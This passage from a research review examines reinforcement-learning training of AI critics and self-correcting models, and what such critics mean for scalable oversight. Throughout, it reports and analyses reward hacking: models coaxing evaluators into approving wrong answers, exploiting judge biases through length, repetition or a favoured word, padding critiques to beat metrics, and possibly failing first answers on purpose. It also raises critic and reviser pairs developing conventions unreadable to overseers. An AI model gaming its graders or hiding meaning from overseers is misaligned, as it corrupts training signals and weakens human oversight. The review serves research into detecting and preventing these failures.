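Biddulph and Carroll's method could help audit a trained critic. In some runs, they showed the strong model high-scoring responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning and asked it to write instructions that would reproduce them. Researchers could do the same with a trained critic's feedback, then check whether an untrained critic that follows the instructions earns similar rewards. If it does, the instructions would describe, in readable form, at least part of what the trained critic had learned.

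Trained critics are more worrying in one respect, because reinforcement learning may weaken a model's reluctance to suggest exploits. The strong models that wrote the prompts seemed reluctant, so Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked them for exploits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers further trained copies of each version on invented documents, some implying that the grader rewards completing the task and others that it rewards honesty. In a coding test where finishing the task required breaking a promise, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first kind of document and 9% after the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The models were not critics, but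 the result suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend more on what it believes its grader rewards.

### When the same model advises and grades

Scores can also diverge from quality without training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model gave each essay feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this five times. Three people then scored each version without seeing the feedback or the other versions of that essay.

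With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

Seeing the earlier conversation seems to affect the judge's scores more than being the same model as the writer does. Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and writer share blind spots because they are the same model, but when a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also clear when the judge and writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers.

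This is a problem for rewards such as TAISCORE, whose judge reads the critique and may be persuaded by it that the advice worked. A second judge that scores the revision without seeing the critique would provide a check.

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the essay experiment with current models, so its results may not hold for them. But later work shows the same gap between score and quality when models train against a fixed judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get the evaluator to answer "Yes" to wrong solutions.

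### Grading the critique directly

Developers could reward the critique's own quality instead of relying on the reviser, but a critic can game this reward too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains models to critique two responses and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice gives a weak signal of critique quality, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct choices.

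The paper therefore added a reward for matching critiques written by people. It first measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Rewarding recall led the model to make the surplus points mentioned earlier, which raised the reward but lowered the model's benchmark scores.

The next measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. A critique earned the reward if its F1 was above 0.5. With this measure, the model began to repeat itself, and the following example suggests why repetition might help earn the reward. It assumes that the human made two points and that the measure counts each repetition as a separate match.

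| Model's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matching point | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Ten points, two of them matching | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| One matching point and two others | 50% | 33% | 0.40 |
| The same matching point four times and two others | 50% | 67% | 0.57 |

Recall favors the list of ten points. F1 removes that advantage, but repeating one point is enough to make a failing critique pass.

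The paper tried several remedies. It counted only core points, so that minor complaints would not earn reward, and told the model comparing the critiques to check for repetition first. It also withheld the critique reward when the choice was wrong. Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy was 63.4% with this last rule, 62.8% without it, and 61.6% with no critique reward. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The rule helped only slightly, although without it the critiques stopped improving or got worse late in training.

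Human critiques are expensive, so the paper also trained a second model to predict the critique reward where no human critique existed. When this model stayed fixed, its predictions became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. Updating it throughout training kept it accurate but required a continuing supply of examples with human critiques.

GPT-5 mini judged critiques much more accurately when it could compare them with a human critique. On 49 labeled examples, it was right 86% of the time when it compared a critique's core points with a human's, and 49% of the time when it judged the critique directly. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a judge needs some independent account of the faults.

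The critique reward also improved revisions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote answers to HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, 87.2% were correct with feedback from the model trained with this reward, compared with 82.3% with feedback from a model trained only on choices. So a critique reward can be useful even though it needs protection against gaming.

### Making exploits less profitable

One protection is to give the grader the right answer in some cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, doing this for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse. A critic trained mainly on a judge's scores could also be trained on some problems with answer keys. This should help most if the critic can't distinguish these problems from the rest, since otherwise it could learn to behave differently on them.

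Another approach is to penalize exploits as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for counseling and creative writing on the scores of a reward model. Every five steps, a separate language model examined 32 responses for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could add a penalty. A judge then applied the penalties to every response.

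Without penalties, the reward kept rising while the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found did not prevent new reward hacking.

If developers applied such penalties to revisions, the critiques that led to those revisions would also earn less reward. This would penalize a critic that doesn't mention an exploit the reviser already uses, an omission that monitoring only the critiques would miss.

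Developers can also score some revisions with a grader that isn't used to compute the reward. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models learned to exploit a 3-billion-parameter judge with long, repetitive replies, but these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. For programs, the second grader could be a larger set of hidden tests. If the training score rises and the second score doesn't, developers can compare the critiques that led to the affected revisions to find the advice that caused the gap.

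## What changes when critic and reviser learn together, or are one model?

Most of the experiments so far kept the reviser frozen. If the reviser learns, its mistakes change, and a critic that stays the same can become outdated. For example, an agent that has just started training in a simulated online shop may not know how to search for a product, so basic instructions help. Later it may find the right shirt but order the wrong size, and those instructions no longer help.

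*No More Stale Feedback* provides evidence of this change. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed why agents failed at four kinds of task (online shopping, household chores, science experiments and web search) early, midway and late in training. The most common causes shifted on all four, though some errors on the chores and experiments persisted throughout.

### Training both models at once

The paper's method, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the agent. The two start as the same model but have separate parameters. One step goes like this:

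1. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt from 0 to 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight critiques.
3. The agent starts the task again eight times, each time with a different critique.
4. The evaluator scores the new attempts, and GRPO updates both models.

The agent's reward is the score of the new attempt. The critic's reward gives extra weight to gains near the top of the scale:

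reward = ln((1 − old score + 0.1) ÷ (1 − new score + 0.1))

A rise from 0.1 to 0.15 earns ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 earns ln(0.2/0.15), or about 0.29, more than five times as much. The reasoning is that the last small faults are the hardest to find.

GRPO's normalization within each group removes much of this difference, but the formula still affects how far apart the advantages are within a group. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the perfect attempt's advantage is higher than the 0.9 attempt's by 0.94 with the logarithm and by 0.46 without it. On tasks scored only 0 or 1, such as the household chores, the logarithm makes no difference.

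The table shows results with Qwen3-4B as both agent and critic.

| Task | GRPO without a critic | Frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| AlfWorld (chores) | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| SciWorld (experiments) | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| DeepSearch (web search) | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |
| Average | 70.57 | 69.55 | 77.85 |

ECHO raised the average by 7.3 points over plain GRPO and took 11% to 25% longer to train. With the frozen critic, the average was slightly lower than with no critic, mainly because of the science experiments. The pattern was the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

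However, the frozen critic was apparently the original model, with no training as a critic, so the comparison doesn't separate the harm of an outdated critic from that of an untrained one. Training a critic for half the run and then freezing it would separate the two. The best sign of a critic becoming outdated comes from WebShop, where the frozen critic did well early on but fell behind later. Kim and colleagues also got better results by alternating between critic and reviser, though fresh drafts may explain part of their gain.

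Late in ECHO's training on WebShop, a second attempt improved the score by 7.54 points with a critique and by 0.23 without one, so retrying alone doesn't explain the gains. But ECHO's critic sees the official score and the scoring rules, so it doesn't have to work out whether an attempt succeeded. Its prompt also forbids it to question the score, so if the evaluator wrongly marks down a good attempt, the critic has to explain a fault that isn't there.

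The paper warns that a flawed evaluator could teach the critic to suit the evaluator's quirks. This may have contributed to the largest gain, on DeepSearch. The researchers suspect that the critic helped there early on by correcting the agent's output format, to which the evaluator is very sensitive.

### Obedience and shared conventions

When the reviser also learns, it could learn to follow every critique, including unsound ones. In an invented example, 90% of critiques are sound. The reviser succeeds 60% of the time if it follows a sound critique, 10% if it follows an unsound one, and 30% if it ignores the critique. If it follows every critique, it succeeds 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% of the time. If it could recognize and ignore every unsound critique, it would succeed 57% of the time. Learning to follow every critique instead of ignoring them all therefore raises its success rate by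 25 percentage points, while learning to ignore the unsound ones adds only two more.

The two models could also develop shared conventions that give phrases meanings an outsider wouldn't guess. Suppose half of all programs need a full rewrite and half need a small patch, and the right kind of change always works. By chance, the critic writes "check the boundary cases" for 60% of the programs that need a rewrite and 40% of those that need a patch, and "check the data types" for the rest. The reviser does best if it rewrites after the first phrase and patches after the second, which succeeds 60% of the time. Once it does, a critic that can tell the two groups apart can raise success to 100% by always using the first phrase to mean "rewrite" and the second to mean "patch", whether or not the program has a problem with boundary cases or data types.

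ECHO's results don't settle whether either prediction came true. Gemini judged whether each new attempt resolved the problem raised in the critique, but not whether that problem was real. The share of attempts that resolved the problem rose from 75% early in training to 95% late in training on WebShop, and from 75% to 90% on SciWorld. These increases could mean that the agent became more obedient or more capable, or that the critiques became easier to act on.

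The critiques became more specific. On WebShop, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Gemini could sort the critiques into these categories, so they had probably not turned into gibberish, but ordinary words could still have changed meaning. The closest evidence of such a change comes from Lee and colleagues' translation experiment, in which "punk" came to mean "child" while both models were learning.

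Models can accept criticism too readily even without joint training. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had two models answer 327 questions and then face challenges from other models or from themselves. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the figures were 84.1% and 93.2%, respectively. Training the models to answer more accurately hardly changed how often they gave up correct answers.

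Researchers could give a jointly trained reviser false critiques to test whether it follows them. They could also pair a critic from one training run with a reviser from another to test whether models trained together rely on shared conventions.

### A critic that earns reward for confirmed failures

The opposite design makes the critic and the writer opponents. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads a text and flags one claim as false. An outside validator then checks the claim. If it is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. For programs, the critic writes a test input meant to make the program fail.

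The writer never reads the critique, so the critic gains nothing from including an answer in it. The two models also have no reason to develop a shared code, because one model's gain is the other's loss. The critic can still cheat by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the text. The validator for biographies therefore first checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cited, then compares it with Wikipedia.

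This design also reduces the number of checks. A text is free of errors only if its most doubtful claim is true, so a good enough critic can make it unnecessary to check every claim. With Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but used 5.7 times as many checks.

The next table compares versions of the method with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

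| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the writer | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but this was partly because the writer included fewer facts. With the trained critic, the writer made fewer errors than before training and included more correct facts. The random verdicts produced no improvement, so the method depends on a reliable validator.

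By the end of training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic named as errors were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. The trained critic was still wrong more often than right, partly because its prompt always requires it to name exactly one error, even in a text that has none. A person who relied on it would have to check many false alarms.

The evidence for programs is weaker. A frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% after three rounds, while the trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, the writer scored 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

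The validator for programs has a weakness too, because it compares the program's output with that of a reference solution written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, also the starting model for one of the writers. If the program and the reference solution contain the same mistake, the critic gets no reward for finding it.

The validator in *RLAC* doesn't check the critic's explanation in either task. The biography critic has to give a reason for its accusation, but if the claim is false, it earns full reward even when the reason is nonsense.

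### One model that corrects itself

A single model can also try to revise its own answer without a separate critic. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early method for training this. The model answers a problem, gets its answer back with a fixed message that there might be an error, and writes a second answer.

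Before training, this lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

Rewarding only the second answer taught the model to stop editing. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can earn the same reward on its training problems by improving its second answer or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. Supervised training could have the same effect. One model trained on examples that included correct answers left unchanged scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

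SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards a correct second answer while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would write, so the model can earn more only by improving its second attempt. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

Kumar and colleagues recommend that α be greater than 1. The table uses α = 2.

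| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first | Reward for second |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 3 |
| right | right | 1 | 1 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −2 |

The bonus rewards a correction heavily and penalizes spoiling a right answer. But if training credited the first answer with the total reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 3 and two right answers would earn only 2, so the model could gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns of this kind of reward hacking when the reward is only the difference between attempts, and notes that SCoRe calculates the reward for each attempt independently.

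With separate rewards, the first answer gets no reward for a later correction. Subtracting the first score from the second answer's reward then makes no difference on average, for the same reason as with critics. The bonus makes success on the second attempt count 1 + α times as much, so training puts more weight on improving it.

After SCoRe training, accuracy on MATH was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Before training, the second attempt had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points; now it raised it by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The bonus contributed modestly, as training without it gave a final accuracy of 62.6%, or nine fewer correct answers on the 500 test problems.

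On HumanEval, a version trained from Gemini 1.0 Pro improved more by correcting its programs than the original model did. It fixed wrong programs on 15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9% before training. Its first attempts were 1.3 points less accurate than the original model's, a difference of about two problems. That drop is too small to suggest that it was failing on purpose.

*S²R* (2025) adds explicit self-checks. Its supervised examples contain up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that marks it as wrong, and end with a correct solution. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this checking and correcting.

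Abbasloo and Cheng found that a model trained with SCoRe gave up correct answers under challenge about as often as an untrained model. In their own method, a model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and then gives a final answer. They reward the answers and the judgment but never the opposing argument, so the model can't earn reward by making that argument easier to dismiss.

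Their reward also gives the model little reason to get its first answer wrong on purpose. If the first answer is right and the model keeps it, the model earns 1 for the first answer, 1 for the final one and 0.4 for a correct ruling, or 2.4 in total. If the first answer and the opposing one are both wrong, a right final answer earns 2, and the 0.4 for a correct ruling again brings the total to 2.4. Against eleven strong challengers, models trained this way gave up fewer correct answers than models trained in ordinary ways. The difference was 25.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 for Gemma-2 9B.

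The opposing arguments would not make good critiques for a human reader, though, because the model is instructed to argue against its answer even when the answer looks right, and nothing rewards it for raising true objections.

### Critiques within the reasoning

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to critique its own reasoning as it solves math problems. After each step, the model writes a short critique and marks the step correct or incorrect. It learned first from 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5, then through reinforcement learning.

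One reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and another on whether the last critique judges that answer correctly. The second reward applies only to the words in critiques, so that the model isn't directly rewarded for writing answers that are easy to judge. Neither reward checks the critiques of earlier steps.

Xu and colleagues report no evidence of reward hacking "in extensive inspection". As evidence, they report that the model rejected 21% of its final answers, compared with the 29% that were wrong, and 23% of its steps, compared with the roughly 19% that were wrong according to GPT-5 mini. They also give an example in which a critique correctly rejects a false formula.

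The model didn't give every answer the same verdict, but neither would a model that rejected 21% of answers at random. The actual model's accuracy is better evidence, because it caught 42.6% of wrong answers and accepted 89.8% of right ones, while random rejection would have caught 21% and accepted 79%. The critiques therefore contain information about which answers are wrong, though they miss more than half of them.

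The comparison for steps also depends on the judge. On AIME 2024, the model rejected 24% of its steps. GPT-5 mini marked 19% as wrong, but Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger judge, marked 10%.

Xu and colleagues give one example of a good critique, which can't show how often critiques are true. They also give a bad one, in which the model approved the claim that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs (the correct figure is 3 million). It would be better to take a random sample of critiques and check whether each stated fault exists. The results also come from a single training run of one small model.

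The critiques may have had little influence on the answers. The trained model averaged 48.4% on five benchmarks when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when its prompt told it only to reason. If the later steps don't depend on the critiques, rewarding the final answer does little to train the model either to exploit them or to make them useful.

Xu and colleagues also tried rewarding reasoning steps according to the model's own correct or incorrect marks, which could encourage the model to approve its own work. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points, and the researchers did not consider the gain robust. They did not report whether the model became more lenient in marking its own steps.

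### What an overseer loses

When the critic and reviser are separate models and the critique is a message between them, researchers can delete the critique, replace it with a false one, or give it to another reviser. They can also freeze the reviser while they train the critic. This is impossible with a single model, as in the web-page experiments by Meng and colleagues, because training the critic also changes the writer.

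SCoRe produces no critique to read, because its prompt asks only for a corrected solution. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1, then wrote a correct solution with the answer 3, without identifying the error in the first, which was to treat 192 as having a remainder of 1. A reader has to compare the two solutions line by line to find that error.

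Using one model for both roles also makes the critique less independent, since the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can keep the model from noticing it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, warns that a model that both writes and judges can inflate its own scores, as in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues' format uses tags to mark where each critique begins and ends, so it keeps some of the advantages of a separate message. Researchers could stop the model partway through a solution, reverse a critique's verdict, and let the model continue. If the next steps stay the same, the model isn't using the critique. If they change, researchers could repeat the test with a critique that invents a fault, to see whether the model abandons a correct step.

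## Can critics trained this way help people check AI work?

In nearly every experiment so far, a model read the critique. People who work on AI safety care more about human readers because of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers. If the raters keep missing one kind of mistake, training rewards answers that contain it, and the model can learn to write answers that look right but aren't.

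A critic might help because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. A programmer might need an hour to discover that a function fails on an empty list, but only a minute to confirm it once someone points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues built their critics on this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes scalable oversight from self-correction. Scalable oversight aims to help a person judge an existing answer more accurately, while self-correction aims to improve the answer itself. Critics rewarded for the quality of the revised answer are trained for self-correction, so their value for oversight needs separate evidence.

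### Critics trained for human readers

Saunders and colleagues trained models to imitate critiques that people had written, without reinforcement learning. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, with or without the model's critiques. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the intended flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The researchers judged about the same share of the labelers' complaints valid in both cases (71% and 73%), so the labelers weren't simply accepting whatever the model wrote.

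In the same project, researchers tested whether a model states all the flaws it can detect. The model wrote two answers, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing the better one. One used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, after a person or a program had judged how serious the stated flaws were. On summaries and logic puzzles, the estimate led to better choices, which suggests that the critiques left out something the model had detected. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques led to better choices. For summaries, the gap didn't shrink as models grew. But an estimate can also draw on clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style that often goes with poor summaries, so the gap may overstate how much the critiques left out.

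McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code and added reinforcement learning. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered programs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained a critic based on GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to earn high predicted ratings. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a program.

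CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The successes and the false alarms are linked, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues adjusted the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of passages criticized

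With a larger bonus, the critic catches more bugs but also invents more. The researchers didn't know which setting would help raters most, and it presumably depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. In a made-up example, suppose that on 100 buggy programs, short critiques catch 50 bugs and make 50 false claims, while long ones catch 70 and make 300. If a reader needs five minutes to dismiss a false claim, catching the 20 extra bugs takes about 21 more hours, or about an hour each. That time is well spent on pacemaker software but not on a homework exercise. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

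In another test, the critic reviewed answers in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who looked at the answer again with the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general.

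### Do people become more accurate?

Unlike those two projects, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people got better at telling good answers from bad ones, which requires accepting the good ones as well as rejecting the bad. Raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers varied which parts of the fact-checker's output the raters saw, and analyzed the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these.

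Of nine forms of help, only showing search results and quoted evidence, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not reduce accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to always defer to the AI.

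The benefit also disappeared once the pool of raters had more practice. By then, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. A critic that helps beginners may therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate.

People with assistance should also do better than they would by simply trusting the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and an artificial language, and let them question a model that was right 75% of the time. The people's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped when the model was wrong, though this finding was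 exploratory.

Two studies of debate also found benefits from hearing both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 became more accurate after an AI debate (from 64.2% to 71.1%) and less accurate after hearing a single AI adviser (from 63.4% to 55.9%). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But people were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

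These single advisers had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. A critic that is free to approve a good answer should do less damage. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than the AI at answering exam questions but better at criticizing its answers. In one mathematics test, they were right 53.12% of the time when criticizing, compared with 46.09% for the AI's answers.

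None of these studies used a critic trained on end-task reward, and no published study appears to have measured whether such a critic makes people more accurate.

### The case for end-task critics

Xie and colleagues argue that a weaker critic can guide a stronger model, as theirs did with GPT-4o on hard programming problems. Oversight needs this because people will want trusted, weaker systems to help check more capable ones. Xi and colleagues call critic training an effective method for scalable oversight and see promise in their critics' gains on unfamiliar tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they report an average gain of 5.70% on such tasks, compared with 9.02% on the kinds of tasks used in training.

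End-task reward might also narrow the gap Saunders and colleagues found. Detecting a fault helps the reviser only if the critic writes it down, so the reward encourages the critic to state the faults it detects. The training also needs no human critiques, so it could continue on problems where people can't write good ones.

Xie and colleagues add a simulation in which good advice makes up for poor judgment. If each round of revision keeps 90% of right answers right and repairs 30% of wrong ones, the share of right answers approaches 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% over many rounds, whatever it was at the start. With weaker advice that keeps 70% and repairs 15%, the share approaches only 33%.

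### When nobody has an answer key

End-task training usually needs tests or an answer key. Oversight matters most where neither exists, because developers who can check answers automatically have less need of a critic.

One option is to train the critic on tasks with checkable answers and then use it on tasks without them. Results so far support this when the new tasks are close to the training tasks. Xi and colleagues trained on school mathematics and tested on university-level questions, a much smaller step than from mathematics to a legal argument or a research plan. CriticGPT found problems in mostly non-code answers, but it learned from human ratings of critiques, so its success may not carry over to critics trained on revisions.

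Another reply is to replace the answer key with a judge model. Kim and colleagues did this for research reports and creative writing, and their critic improved both. This removes the practical obstacle but brings back the original problem, because a judge model can also miss faults, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found.

### When the reader is a person

A critique such as "Start again and list every number" can help a reviser without showing a person what is wrong. The critiques by Saunders and colleagues, in contrast, helped people find flaws but improved the model's revisions only when it had selected the best of several critiques. Giving the model several attempts to revise without a critique may have worked even better.

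A critic that helps five different models might still not help a person, because people and models can respond quite differently to the same text. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debates that helped people had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Defenders can reply that people and revising models need much the same information, and that critics which start from ordinary language models write readable English. The successful transfers to other revisers support this up to a point, but only a test with people can show whether these critics help them.

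### When the verdict is wrong

In the simulation by Xie and colleagues, three quarters of the answers end up right, but nothing in the process identifies the wrong ones. That is acceptable if the goal is a slightly better average, but not if a person has to decide whether to run a particular program.

Xi and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding the verdict, though their critic still misjudged more than half of the answers to unfamiliar science questions. More accurate verdicts may not be enough either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared five pairs of models, each with a stronger critic and a weaker judge. The critic helped in three pairs, where it classified answers better than the judge did alone and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic's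 text to summarize. Where critics helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit.

Developers could also hide the critic's verdict and show people only the evidence, as Jain and colleagues did. For a program, the evidence could be an input that makes it fail, which a person can test without trusting the critic. But end-task reward doesn't require the critic to supply such an input.

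### Three things to reward

These objections partly come from the choice of training target. Developers could reward the reviser's success, a person's accuracy, or a confirmed fault.

| Target | What earns reward | What it costs | How a critic can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviser's success | a revision that passes the tests or pleases a judge model | one revision and one grading per critique | state the answer, recommend a full rewrite, exploit weak tests |
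| Person's accuracy | a person who reaches the right verdict on the first answer | one human judgment per critique, plus known verdicts | persuade with length, confidence or invented faults |
| Confirmed fault | a stated fault that a checker upholds | planted bugs, failing tests or expert notes | list many guesses, report trivial faults, give a false reason for a real failure |

Training a critic on how accurately people judge work with its help would come closest to what oversight needs, but collecting those judgments would take far too long. The assisted raters in Jain and colleagues' main comparison checked about 14 sentences an hour. At that speed, judging the 1.2 million critiques from CTRL's training would take about 85,000 hours. Developers would have to use a model in place of people for most of the training, and the critic could then learn to exploit that model.

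Critics have already learned to exploit the model that judges them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to argue against the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Compared with training without a critic, training with the word-limited critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But Kenton and colleagues note that the limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

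They also used answer keys to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which is the model version of the second target. The critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions were noisy and hard to change. Even a perfect version of this reward wouldn't guarantee true critiques. In the counting example, "You miscounted the multiples of 3" is false, but a person who believes it will correctly reject the answer 53, and the critic will earn full reward.

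Only the confirmed-fault target directly rewards critics for accurately describing what is wrong. McAleese and colleagues used a version of this target by inserting bugs, so raters knew which fault a good critique should mention. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did far worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good. But inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models naturally make.

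*DeepCritic* finds natural errors automatically. It cuts a mathematical solution off after each step and has a model finish it several times. It labels a step as the first error if every attempt fails from that step and from each later one, while more than half succeed from each earlier step. This takes no human labor but requires an answer key. It also locates the error without identifying what is wrong, so a critic can earn the reward by naming the right step for the wrong reason.

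Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, check the content of critiques that compare two responses. Only 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples came with human critiques. From these, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique should make, and to mark each one as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under review. The critique's score is

score = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

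With three points matched, one missing and none incorrect, the score is 6/7, or about 0.86. The critic gets credit for this score only if it also prefers the right response. The formula counts only points on the list, so adding ten invented faults that aren't on it would leave the score at 0.86. A critic trained this way could therefore still waste a reader's time. *RLAC* requires exactly one accusation per text, which prevents long lists of invented faults but forces some false alarms. A fault-based reward for oversight would need to penalize each false claim and reward the critic for reporting no faults when there are none.

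### An experiment that would decide between them

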